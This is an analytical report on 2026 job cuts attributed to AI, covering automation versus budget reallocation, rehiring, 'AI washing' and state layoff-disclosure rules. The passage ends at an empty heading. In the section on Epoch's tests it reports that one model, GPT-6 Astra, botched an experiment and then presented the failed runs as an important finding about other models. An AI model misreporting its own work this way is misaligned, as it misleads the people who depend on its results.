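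Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made one of the most specific claims that software was doing people's jobs. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) recounts figures Klarna published in February 2024, which showed that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this equaled the work of 700 full-time employees. Few companies that cite AI name and measure the work it does, as Klarna did, but its estimate doesn't show how many positions were eliminated.

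Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Bussewitz (2026) reported in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* that its chief executive acknowledged the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs. The chatbot may still have answered most chats and handled the routine ones well, while customers with harder problems needed a person. In that case, Klarna had automated some of its staff's tasks and wrongly assumed that this replaced their jobs.

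Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a smaller but clearer test, because it cut specific positions after introducing specific software. According to Huxiu, the bank withdrew 45 planned job cuts after its AI customer service system went live and calls to its human staff rose. Neither case would count towards the US total, but both involve customer service, where replacing whole jobs should be comparatively easy.

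In the United States, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interviewed people at 58 of its business customers. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that only two of the companies described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its products rarely lead to job losses, and its customers may not want to talk about dismissals. But job replacement should be easiest to find at companies that already pay for AI, so two out of 58 is still low.

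### Task automation mostly reduces hiring

Two thirds of the companies in the Anthropic interviews were hiring less because of AI. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an AI agent to check whether documents met its approval rules, then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. At another, AI let executives query the company's databases themselves, so the company saw no need for junior analysts.

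Neely also quotes the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow, who told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

The retailer in the example could shrink its team in the same way. If a tenth of the staff left each year and it replaced nobody, a team of ten would shrink to about seven in a little over three years. The retailer would not have to announce any layoffs, so Challenger would have nothing to count. Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts therefore probably understates the effect of task automation. It may also give too much weight to budget reallocation, since an employer that needs money this year can't wait three years for people to leave.

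Job postings give a broader view of the same process. Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million US postings that the analytics firm Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and judge whether current AI tools could substantially shorten each task without lowering its quality. They then used these judgments to give each posting an exposure score.

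Average exposure across all postings can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs or because they change what those jobs involve. If *s* is a job category's share of postings and *e* is its exposure, the average is the sum of *s* × *e* over all categories, and its change has three parts:

change in average exposure = Σ(Δs × e) + Σ(s × Δe) + Σ(Δs × Δe)

The first term measures a shift in hiring between kinds of job, the second measures changes in the tasks within those jobs, and the third covers both happening together. From the third quarter of 2023, the shift in hiring accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, changes in tasks for 39.5% and the combination for 8.5%. For senior positions, the shift in hiring accounted for 71%.

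So a large part of the adjustment took place within jobs that employers were still advertising, which a count of job cuts can't show. The calculation divides up the change but doesn't establish that AI caused it. Average exposure rose until early 2022 and partly recovered after 2023, so it did not simply fall as AI spread. The end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced advertising for programmers and other exposed jobs. The changes in tasks are better evidence of AI's influence, because a hiring slump alone would not obviously make employers rewrite their job descriptions.

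### What late-2026 models could do

Tests on real work suggest that even models much newer than those available in April could do only parts of a skilled office job. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

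Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. Someone who knew the subject would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment.

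Epoch also found that it could largely hand over the making of basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, so the group dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Epoch did not report cutting any jobs as a result. The same month, Mantell and Stewart wrote that Epoch was still growing and advertised jobs in research, design and other areas.

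Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported a much higher best score, with Claude Fable 5.2 averaging 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, but none of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The rapid rise in scores suggests that models could meet that standard soon.

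Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was more impressed by the same model. He called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. But he added that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. So he and Epoch agree that a model can be excellent at many tasks without being able to do a whole job.

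The models available in April were older and presumably weaker, so they are unlikely to have replaced many whole jobs like those at Epoch, though they may have replaced simpler ones. Employers may also accept worse work than Epoch would if it is much cheaper, so they could replace people with software that failed all of Epoch's tests.

### How far payroll cuts pay for AI

Many employers do say that they are paying for AI by cutting staff. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reports on a survey by the research firm Gartner of businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue. It found that 54% planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales, general and administrative staff. The survey also asked where the money was coming from:

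| Source of money for AI | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| New money added to the total budget | 46% |
| Savings on staff or consultants | 25% |
| Budgets outside IT, such as marketing | 23% |
| Cuts to other software | 15% |
| Savings from AI already in use | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because businesses could name several sources. About six times as many businesses were paying for AI with savings on staff or consultants as with savings AI had already produced. If task automation were already saving large sums, the last row should be higher. But some of the savings on staff may have come from automation, and the survey doesn't separate employees from consultants.

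For the largest technology companies, payroll cuts can cover only a small part of the cost of AI. Their combined capital spending was heading toward $725 billion in 2026, mostly for data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta announced about 32,750 job cuts between January and April, counting everyone eligible for Microsoft's buyouts. A generous estimate is that each cut saves $500,000 a year, based on Snap, which expected to save just over $500 million from about 1,000 layoffs and other changes.

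32,750 × $500,000 = $16.4 billion, or about 2% of $725 billion

The effect on reported profits is different because companies spread the cost of buildings and equipment over the years they use them. Spread over five years, $725 billion is $145 billion a year, and the same payroll saving would offset about 11% of that. Meta's explanation that its cuts would help "offset" other investments is therefore believable if it meant a partial offset. Andy Challenger's remark is also right about the direction in which money was moving, but it would be misleading to infer that companies were paying for data centers mainly with the salaries they saved by cutting jobs.

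The calculation doesn't apply to an ordinary company that buys AI subscriptions. Its bill is far smaller, and laying off a few people could save enough to cover it.

Other counts also combine the routes. TechTarget (2026) reported that Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks technology layoffs, had counted more than 127,000 layoffs in 2026 and attributed more than 97,000 of them (about 76%) to AI. The site's AI label covers layoffs that fund AI investment, replace people with AI or respond to disruption AI has caused in a company's market. TechTarget introduced the figures by saying that many businesses were citing "AI replacing humans", then doubted that this was the real reason for all the layoffs. The label's definition gives grounds for that doubt.

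### Cuts based on expectations

Some employers have cut jobs before AI could do the work. In January 2026, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported on a survey of executives that suggested companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a Duke University survey of chief financial officers. John Graham, one of the researchers, called the productivity gains that executives believed they were seeing "more of a wish than a realized fact".

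McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) compared expectations with results:

| McKinsey's surveys | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year, 2025 | 32% |
| Reported that AI had reduced headcount over the past year, 2026 | 14% |
| Expect AI to reduce headcount over the next year, 2026 | 39% |

The number of respondents who reported reductions was less than half the number who had expected them. If that ratio holds, about 17% will report reductions in 2027. Most organizations that expected AI to reduce headcount evidently waited or changed their minds, and any that cut jobs in anticipation of AI must be among the 14% that reported reductions. Davenport and Srinivasan's finding therefore probably applies to a minority of companies, although a few very large employers could still account for many of the cuts in Challenger's count.

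In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Goldman Sachs survey of its bankers had found that 11% of their client companies were cutting jobs because of AI, including 31% of those in technology, media and communications. But 47% of the bankers said their clients were mainly using AI to raise productivity and revenue, and only a fifth said mostly to cut costs.

Surveys that measure only expectations are much less informative. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years, which could mean eliminating a single position.

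If most cuts followed successful automation, the companies that made them should get better returns from AI. Gartner looked for this pattern in a survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. This result fits budget reallocation and anticipatory cuts better than job replacement. It doesn't rule out task automation, because a company that keeps all its staff and provides better service may profit just as much as one that dismisses three in ten.

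The cuts may also have reduced the returns from AI. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) described a study of millions of employee reviews and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements. It found that layoffs damaged employees' attitudes to AI and so offset the expected gains, because those attitudes strongly predict how productive a company becomes when it uses AI. Software that could do part of the work might therefore bring no visible benefit if the remaining employees resented using it.

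### What rehiring shows

An employer that cut jobs too early may have to hire people again. Careerminds, a career transition company, surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had been involved in layoffs. Huxiu reports that 54.6% said AI-related cuts had not been worthwhile because the software needed more human supervision than expected. Of the companies that had made such cuts, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the positions, and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. The retailer in the example would have to rehire if the software freed 30% of the hours but checking its answers used up most of that time.

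Other surveys find that rehiring is common, but their results vary widely. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32% of companies that had eliminated positions because of AI later restored the same or similar ones, according to Huxiu. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of such companies had rehired or expressed regret. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Forrester expected employers to quietly refill half of the positions they had cut, often offshore or at lower pay. An American worker whose position moves abroad has still lost it, but to cheaper labor rather than to AI.

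The least believable figure comes from SHL, a company that sells employment tests. The headline of Joshua Hong's *'AI rebounding'* (2026) says that nearly 20% of US workers whom AI replaced are being asked back. But SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) explains that the 19.1% was a share of all American respondents, including those who had never lost a job to AI. That share of all US workers would be roughly 30 million people, but at the rate of early 2026, US employers lay off only about 21 million people a year for all reasons. Respondents may have counted losing a few tasks as being replaced, or the sample may have been unusual. Either way, the survey can't show how common rehiring is.

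Several of these firms also make money when employers hire or when workers change jobs. The individual cases are more informative. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality control tools performed worse than expected. According to SmarterArticles, it did so over three years, and many but not all of the engineers were former employees. This shows that Ford had expected too much of its software, but not that it had dismissed 350 engineers because of AI.

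Bussewitz's interviews suggest why employers make this mistake. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, said that companies overlook the work people do outside their job descriptions, such as calling an impromptu meeting or building trust within a team. Procedures for work such as bookkeeping are also often poorly documented. An employer that automates only the tasks it has written down may overestimate how many hours the software will save.

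### Tasks and jobs in the coverage

Challenger, Gray & Christmas explained its view more fully in its March report than in April's. In March, Andy Challenger said companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs". He thought AI was already replacing roles at technology companies, and said that elsewhere, "while it can't replace jobs completely, it is costing jobs". Both can be true, as with the retailer's software, which couldn't do anyone's whole job but still led to three people losing theirs. He also said that many companies were redefining job descriptions based on what AI could do, which is the kind of change that Wang and colleagues measured.

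Coverage of the April report explained AI spending better than the automation of tasks. CBS News quoted the remark about money and explained that some technology companies were moving spending from labor to AI. eWeek and HR Dive also connected layoffs with AI spending. Readers of all three could learn that a company might cut jobs to pay for AI even if it had no software doing the work.

The CBS News article described AI replacing jobs and companies cutting jobs to pay for AI, but did not explain that AI could take over part of a job. JBizNews wrote of companies "eliminating jobs", which is compatible with all four routes, unlike "replaced", which implies that something now does the work.

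In October, Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that labor data did not support stories of AI "replacing" workers en masse. Her statement is compatible with Challenger's count, because an employer can blame AI for thousands of cuts without using it to replace anyone.

### Whether the route matters

The best reason to separate the routes is that they lead to different forecasts. If April's cuts came mostly from task automation, the rise in Epoch's scores suggests that many more will follow. If they came mostly from budget reallocation, they should follow companies' spending on AI, and a fall in investment could end them even as the models improved. Cuts made in anticipation of AI should partly reverse if the software falls short of expectations. Extrapolating from the April figure could therefore get the direction of future cuts wrong, as well as their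 size. AI-attributed cuts fell sharply from August to October while models were still improving, so in the short term they do not seem to follow what AI can do.

The routes also call for different policies. If software is taking over the same tasks at many employers, their workers may need to train for another occupation. A recruiter whom a company dismissed to pay for data centers may still find recruiting work elsewhere, and retraining could waste a year. A rule that applies only when AI replaces workers, like the one in Montefiore's union contract, might not cover that recruiter. And if task automation mainly reduces hiring, help for dismissed workers will not reach the people whom automation affects most. Neely argues that it harms entry-level workers, who never get the jobs in which they would have learned the trade.

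People who lose their jobs stop being paid whether their employer bought software that does the work or spent the money on a data center. This is a good reason to give all dismissed workers the same income support without asking them to prove what part AI played.

But the reason affects what laid-off workers should do next, such as whether to look for the same kind of work or wait for their old employer to rehire them, and some evidently want to know it. In SHL's survey, 40% of workers whose employers had asked them to return wanted full transparency about how AI would be used in their role, almost as many as the 42% who wanted written guarantees of job security.

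## AI washing and how to test for it

Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, defines AI washing as falsely attributing workforce reductions to AI. The employer would have made the same cuts without AI, whereas AI plays some part in causing job cuts in cases of job replacement, task automation, budget reallocation and anticipatory cuts.

An announcement can also be partly AI washing, as when an employer blames AI for all of its cuts even though weak sales would have forced some of them anyway.

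### Excuses, budgets and mistakes

The test for AI washing is whether the employer would have made the same job cuts without AI. Testing instead whether software now does the work makes AI washing look more common than it is.

| Case | Would the employer have made the cuts without AI? | Is its explanation true? |
|---|---|---|
| AI washing | Yes | No |
| Budget reallocation, openly explained | No | Yes |
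| Mistaken optimism about AI | No | The employer believes it, but the software falls short |

Klarna's reversal belongs in the last row. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive had frozen hiring because of AI, so he seems to have believed his own forecast. Rehiring is generally better evidence that a company misjudged AI than that it used AI as an excuse, since a company that cut jobs because of weak sales has little reason to refill them until sales recover.

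Mark Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI come under pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to show one. Such a manager might falsely claim that AI had made the workers unnecessary. The cuts would still not be AI washing in the sense used here, because they would not have happened without the spending on AI.

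### The skeptics' argument

The case against the AI count has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers had other reasons to cut jobs.
2. Naming AI pleases investors more than naming those reasons would.
3. Nobody checks the reason an employer gives.
4. So the count overstates AI's role.

The best-known skeptics each accept only part of this argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI comes closest to asserting its conclusion. He told CNBC-TV18 in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", in which people blamed AI for layoffs they would have made otherwise, but said he did not know what percentage of layoffs this explained. In the same answer he said there was also some real displacement, and that he expected the effect of AI doing jobs to become "palpable" within a few years, along with new kinds of work. Altman has an interest in making both claims, since the first deflects some blame for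 layoffs from his industry and the second promotes its products.

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics supports the first two premises. In a January briefing quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, it said it suspected that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to avoid admitting to problems such as past over-hiring. It also cited Challenger's figures for the first 11 months of 2025, when employers attributed only 4.5% of announced cuts to AI, while blaming market and economic conditions for 245,000. That evidence is now much weaker because AI's share was 26% by April 2026, so the argument depends much more on the suspicion about motives.

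Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, gave the fullest account of why companies might blame AI for job cuts that had other causes. Her research center had found no major disruption of the labor market by AI. She said a chief executive who had mismanaged the past few years would not admit it to shareholders, but would talk about a changing world and investments for the future. She named falling immigration, tariffs and uncertain policy as problems that companies could use AI to cover for. According to HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, she also thought some companies avoided blaming tariffs because they feared the political consequences.

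Oxford Economics and Gimbel both wrote or spoke before the April report. Ed Yardeni, the economist in CBS News' story about that report, pointed out that layoffs in professional and business services had been 150,000 higher in March than a year earlier. He was not making the skeptics' case, and the story presented the increase as some evidence of job losses from AI. This evidence is weak because the increase was almost ten times the number of cuts that employers in all industries attributed to AI that month, and the sector includes temporary staffing agencies and cleaning companies as well as firms that employ analysts.

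### Did employers have other reasons?

Analysts at Goldman Sachs compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with others in the same industries. The companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits. Clifford reports that the analysts thought the layoffs might really have been a way to offset these costs.

Fast-growing capital spending is ambiguous evidence, though. A company that borrows to build data centers and then cuts payroll would show the same pattern, and it would be telling the truth if it told investors that AI was the reason for the cuts. Goldman's comparison is therefore better evidence against job replacement than for AI washing.

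The tariff figures fit Gimbel's suspicion. Employers cited tariffs for only 331 job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, according to the July report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But a company that wanted to avoid an argument with the White House could have blamed economic conditions just as easily as AI.

A company may also have another reason for layoffs that doesn't fully explain them. If its profits were weak, for example, it might have cut 5% of its staff without AI and 10% with it. Even a complete list of its financial troubles would not show how many jobs it would have cut without AI.

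### Does naming AI please investors?

If it does, share prices should rise, or at least not fall, when companies announce AI layoffs. Three sets of figures suggest they usually don't rise.

| Who measured it | Announcements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | Layoffs that companies explained by benign factors such as automation | Shares fell by an average of 2% |
| Mark Ma and colleagues, 2026 | AI-related layoffs over five years | Average return close to zero |
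| CNBC, May 2026 | AI-related layoffs at 23 companies | 56% of the companies' shares fell, by an average of 25% |

Goldman's result surprised its analysts because investors had traditionally welcomed layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring and sold shares when layoffs followed falling sales. Their explanation was that investors no longer believed the companies. If so, AI washing was already failing to persuade its intended audience by the end of 2025.

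Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, found that the share-price reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. One exception was the payments company Block, whose shares jumped.

The CNBC figures, which the Taiwanese site TechNews reported, are the weakest evidence, though they look the most dramatic. Share prices fell at 56% of 23 companies, or 13 of them. If each price were as likely to fall as to rise, 13 or more would fall about one time in three. According to the newsletter Briefs, CNBC also compared prices on the day of each announcement with prices in mid-May, so the changes for older announcements may also reflect months of other news, including the tariffs and the war in Iran that Briefs mentions.

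None of these studies quite tests the premise. An executive who has already decided to dismiss 1,000 people is choosing between naming AI as the reason and naming something else, such as weak demand. A 2% fall after naming AI would be a good result if the honest explanation would have caused a 10% fall.

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that a company's shares can suffer more when it explains layoffs honestly. 金融界's *AI浪潮推动企业裁员 美股财报季重组公告料同比增20%* (2026) reports that shares in PayPal and Microsoft rose slightly after the companies announced cuts, while those of Volvo Cars fell sharply when it blamed its cuts on shrinking demand in Asia. Chris Armstrong, a strategist at the bank Berenberg, said the reaction depended largely on whether investors thought a company was adjusting from a position of strength or acting under pressure. But investors in Volvo had just learned that its sales were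 in trouble, which would have hurt the shares whatever the company said about jobs. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study would need to compare companies in equally bad shape that explained similar layoffs differently.

Shares in the shoe company Allbirds, an example that often comes up in this debate, rose by about 600% after it announced that it would leave footwear and move into AI. The rise suggests that some investors would pay a great deal for a connection with AI, but it can't show that they reward companies for layoffs, because Allbirds announced a change of business rather than a layoff.

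Executives' beliefs about share prices matter more here than how the prices actually move. An executive who remembers Block and has never read Ma's averages might still name AI in the hope of a jump. Clifford says it is fashionable for chief executives to boast about how much work AI does and to treat a smaller workforce as a "badge of honor". Ally Warson, an investor in AI companies, told CNBC that companies explain layoffs with whatever is in the news. Many executives probably do hope that naming AI will raise their share price, but investors mostly don't react that way.

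### The reasons to keep quiet about AI

In July, Andy Challenger attributed companies' shift from hedging to citing AI aggressively to the desire to appeal to investors and the risk of driving employees away. Because these incentives conflict, they would explain the shift only if the desire to appeal to investors had grown stronger or upsetting employees had become less harmful to companies.

The drawback does seem to be real, since Ma and his colleagues found that layoffs damaged employees' attitudes to AI. In the reviews they studied, employees were most critical of AI when writing about job security. An employer that needs its remaining staff to use AI therefore has a good reason to call the same cuts a reorganization.

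Amazon blamed bureaucracy for its January cuts while pushing hard into AI. Rogelberg counts this in the skeptics' favor, since Amazon did not claim that AI was displacing workers. But if blaming AI were an easy way to please investors, a company that sells AI would probably have done so. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken openly about AI limiting the number of people Amazon would need. Either the cuts had little to do with AI, or Amazon preferred not to say so, in which case they are missing from Challenger's count of AI-related layoffs.

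### Does anyone check?

Challenger does not test for AI washing, but investors and regulators might. David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell warned that companies "can face serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled shareholders about layoffs (Bracewell, 2026). He added that employees tend to know how much their employer uses AI, so they can often tell when it falsely blames AI for layoffs.

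The legal risk probably deters specific lies more than vague ones. A regulator could test a company's claim that its software has taken over 800 people's work, but it is hard to prove that a forecast is dishonest, such as Visa's prediction that AI will reshape its workforce. Since Challenger accepts either kind of statement, companies can have their cuts counted as AI-related at little legal risk.

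Governments have begun to ask employers directly about AI's role in layoffs. New York, Connecticut and California attach the question to the advance notice that employers must give of a large layoff, but the states differ in what they ask and in how far their rules had progressed by December 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) covers all three states, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* gives the details of the California law.

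| Place | What employers must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut | Whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California | Extra details if AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs | Signed on 30 September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
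| United States | AI-related layoffs and other effects on jobs, every quarter | Bills before both houses of Congress |

An Illinois law sometimes grouped with these took effect in January 2026. It requires employers to tell workers when they use AI to make decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal, but not whether AI caused a layoff. A company could use AI to choose whom to dismiss in a layoff caused by weak sales.

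### New York's empty boxes

New York has the only disclosure rule with a substantial record. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state to add a checkbox about AI and automation to the form employers use to give notice of layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reported.

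The fact that none of the 160 companies ticked the box could mean that AI layoffs barely exist in New York, but it could also be chance if only a few companies had any to report. If 1% of the companies should have ticked it, the probability that none would is about 20% (0.99 to the power of 160), compared with 0.03% if 5% should have. A handful of large employers can account for most AI-attributed cuts, so the true share of companies could well be close to 1%, which makes the zero less surprising.

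But the question also covers ordinary automation, which employers have been introducing for decades. It is hard to believe that no warehouse, bank or factory among more than 160 companies had laid off anyone partly because of a machine or a computer program. More likely, many employers left the box empty by default. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers lacked clear guidance on what counts and on whether they had to answer.

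The form doesn't cover some layoffs. New York's rule applies to employers with 50 or more employees and can cover layoffs of as few as 25 people, a lower threshold than the federal one, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. Smaller layoffs need no notice, and neither do buyouts or decisions not to replace people who leave. An employer that cut jobs to pay for AI might also honestly answer no, because its reason for the cuts was the budget, not the technology.

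The first year also ended too early to test the April count. Employers attributed 67,140 cuts to AI from January 2025 through February 2026 and 130,089, nearly twice as many, in the next nine months.

The form could be more useful for checking individual companies. If a company told investors that AI explained its layoffs but left the box on New York's form empty for the same layoffs, at least one of the two answers would be misleading. The company might have exaggerated to shareholders, or it might have told them the truth and been nervous about telling the state.

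### The newer state rules and the federal bill

California's law should cover many more of the cuts that Challenger counts. Employers there announced 93,722 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, 20% of the national total and more than in any other state. Adding New York and Connecticut brings the share to 25%, though Challenger's state totals are only a rough guide. The three laws would still not cover layoffs in Texas and Washington, where Dell, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, unless the companies also laid off enough people in one of the three states.

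California's quarterly summaries will make the disclosures easier to use than separate notices. The law also requires the state to study AI's effects on hiring and the workplace. But it covers layoffs that AI caused, while New York asks employers whether technology contributed, so a California employer with several reasons for a layoff could more easily decide that AI was not the cause. Littler notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged.

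New York may go further by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on AI's effects on hiring and business practices. Its legislature passed a bill to do so in June 2026, according to the Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Unlike a layoff notice, an annual report could include jobs that employers never filled. The bill's sponsors were still pressing Governor Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

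The federal proposal is the most ambitious. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. House members introduced their own version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), in June. Neither had become law by December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

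Under the Senate bill, listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter, as Workplace Privacy Report (2025) explains. The Labor Department would have 180 days from enactment to write rules extending the requirement to some private companies, taking into account their size, revenue and industry. Reports would cover hiring and retraining as well as layoffs. This would fix one weakness of the Challenger count, since a company that dismissed 500 people because of AI and hired 300 others to work with it would have to disclose both.

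Under a legal duty to report AI-related job cuts, the employer would still decide whether AI was the reason, which is the weakness skeptics care about most. The duty would make lying riskier, but it would also give an employer that dislikes publicity a reason to define "AI-related" as narrowly as the law allows.

Andy Challenger's warning that regulation would make companies more guarded also applies to his own firm's figures. The number of job cuts attributed to AI fell from August to October, as California's bill moved toward becoming law, but rose to 20,992 in November, the month after Connecticut's rule took effect. This is a weak test of his prediction because the best-known employers to name AI that month, Procter & Gamble and Allstate, are based in Ohio and Illinois. California's law will provide a better test when it takes effect in July 2027.

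### What employers say in confidence

Anonymous surveys remove most of the motives for lying, because an executive's answers can't impress shareholders, upset employees or draw a regulator's attention. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in its region about AI for three years, and they have consistently reported few layoffs because of it.

Jason Ma (2025) reports in *You’re much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* that 1% of service companies in the 2025 survey had laid off workers because of AI, and 13% expected to do so within six months. The bank cautioned against relying on such expectations. HR Dive reported that about the same share had predicted layoffs the year before, but very few had followed.

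By September 2026, AI use had spread quickly, from 40% to more than 60% of service companies and from 26% to about half of manufacturers, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Layoffs were still uncommon, and companies still adjusted mainly by retraining workers. Some had reduced hiring because of AI, while others had hired people to help them use it.

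Large effects were also unusual in two other surveys. The Dallas Fed found that 10% of executives thought AI had reduced their need for workers, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a study of thousands of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Rogelberg reports that nearly 90% of them said AI had not affected employment at their companies in the previous three years.

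These results can't be compared with the 26%, because the surveys count companies and Challenger counts jobs, and a few large employers can account for most of the jobs. The difference therefore doesn't show that employers tell the truth in private and blame AI in public.

The surveys show that AI layoffs were not common among ordinary employers in the New York region. They would be a much better test of AI washing if they measured how many jobs each company had cut because of AI and gave large employers enough weight. Even then, executives who had mistakenly convinced themselves that AI was the reason would give the same answer in private as in public.

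### A more direct test

The best evidence would come from comparing companies that cited AI with similar companies that didn't. Researchers could match them by industry, sales growth, debt and pandemic hiring, then compare how deeply they cut jobs.

Suppose the companies that cited AI cut 10% of their staff and the matched companies cut 6%. On the simplest reading, those that cited AI would have cut 6% anyway, so 60% of the cuts they attributed to AI were AI washing and AI caused the other 40%.

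That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the matched companies may have cut jobs because of AI without announcing it, which would raise the 6% and make AI washing look more common than it was. But companies in deeper trouble than their accounts show may have the most need for a flattering explanation such as AI. Their cuts would then be larger for reasons unrelated to AI, and the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

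A follow-up a year later would help show whether AI caused the cuts. If software took over the work, the positions should stay closed even where sales have recovered, and the remaining employees should be able to name the software. If an employer blamed AI for cuts caused by weak sales, it should start hiring for the same work once business improves, without having abandoned or scaled back any AI system. Goldman's comparison of companies' finances is a first step towards such a study, but it did not measure how many jobs the companies would have cut without AI.

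### Whether the count is too high

The skeptics have good evidence that some employers had other reasons for their layoffs, and a plausible account of why an executive would prefer to name AI. It is a reasonable guess that some of April's 21,490 cuts were AI washing. The conclusion that the count is too high needs something more, because employers can also leave AI out:

cuts AI caused = 21,490 − cuts wrongly attributed to AI + AI-caused cuts filed under other reasons

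The count is too high only if the cuts wrongly attributed to AI outnumber the AI-driven cuts that employers attributed to other reasons or left unexplained. The skeptics' premises concern only the wrongly attributed cuts. Employers announced 61,897 cuts in April for other reasons or none, so if AI caused even a fairly small share of these, they could offset a good deal of AI washing.

| Share of the 21,490 that was AI washing | Number of cuts | Share of the other 61,897 cuts that AI would have to have caused to cancel it out |
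|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,149 | 3% |
| 25% | 5,373 | 9% |
| 50% | 10,745 | 17% |
| 75% | 16,118 | 26% |

If a tenth of the AI-attributed cuts were AI washing, the count could easily still be too low, because Microsoft's buyouts alone would more than make up the difference if AI was behind them. If half were AI washing, the count would probably be too high. Hidden AI cuts are most likely to be listed under restructuring and cost-cutting, and AI would have to account for 62% of the April cuts in those two categories to make up the difference. Nobody has a good estimate of where the true share lies between a tenth and half, and Altman, the person quoted most on the subject, said he didn't know.

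So the argument shows that the count is off by an unknown amount, but not whether it is too high or too low. The skeptics have a stronger case against the narrower claim that software had taken over the work of 21,490 people. Under that claim, it is also an error to include cuts that employers made to pay for AI, or in the hope that it would work later, even if the employers announced them honestly.

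## Whether labour-market data show displacement

By late 2026, researchers had found no sign that AI had reduced overall US employment. Young workers in AI-exposed occupations were falling behind other young workers, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them, but researchers disagreed about how much of this AI had caused. These findings come from records of jobs, pay and unemployment, so they don't depend on how employers explain their layoffs.

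### How the comparison works

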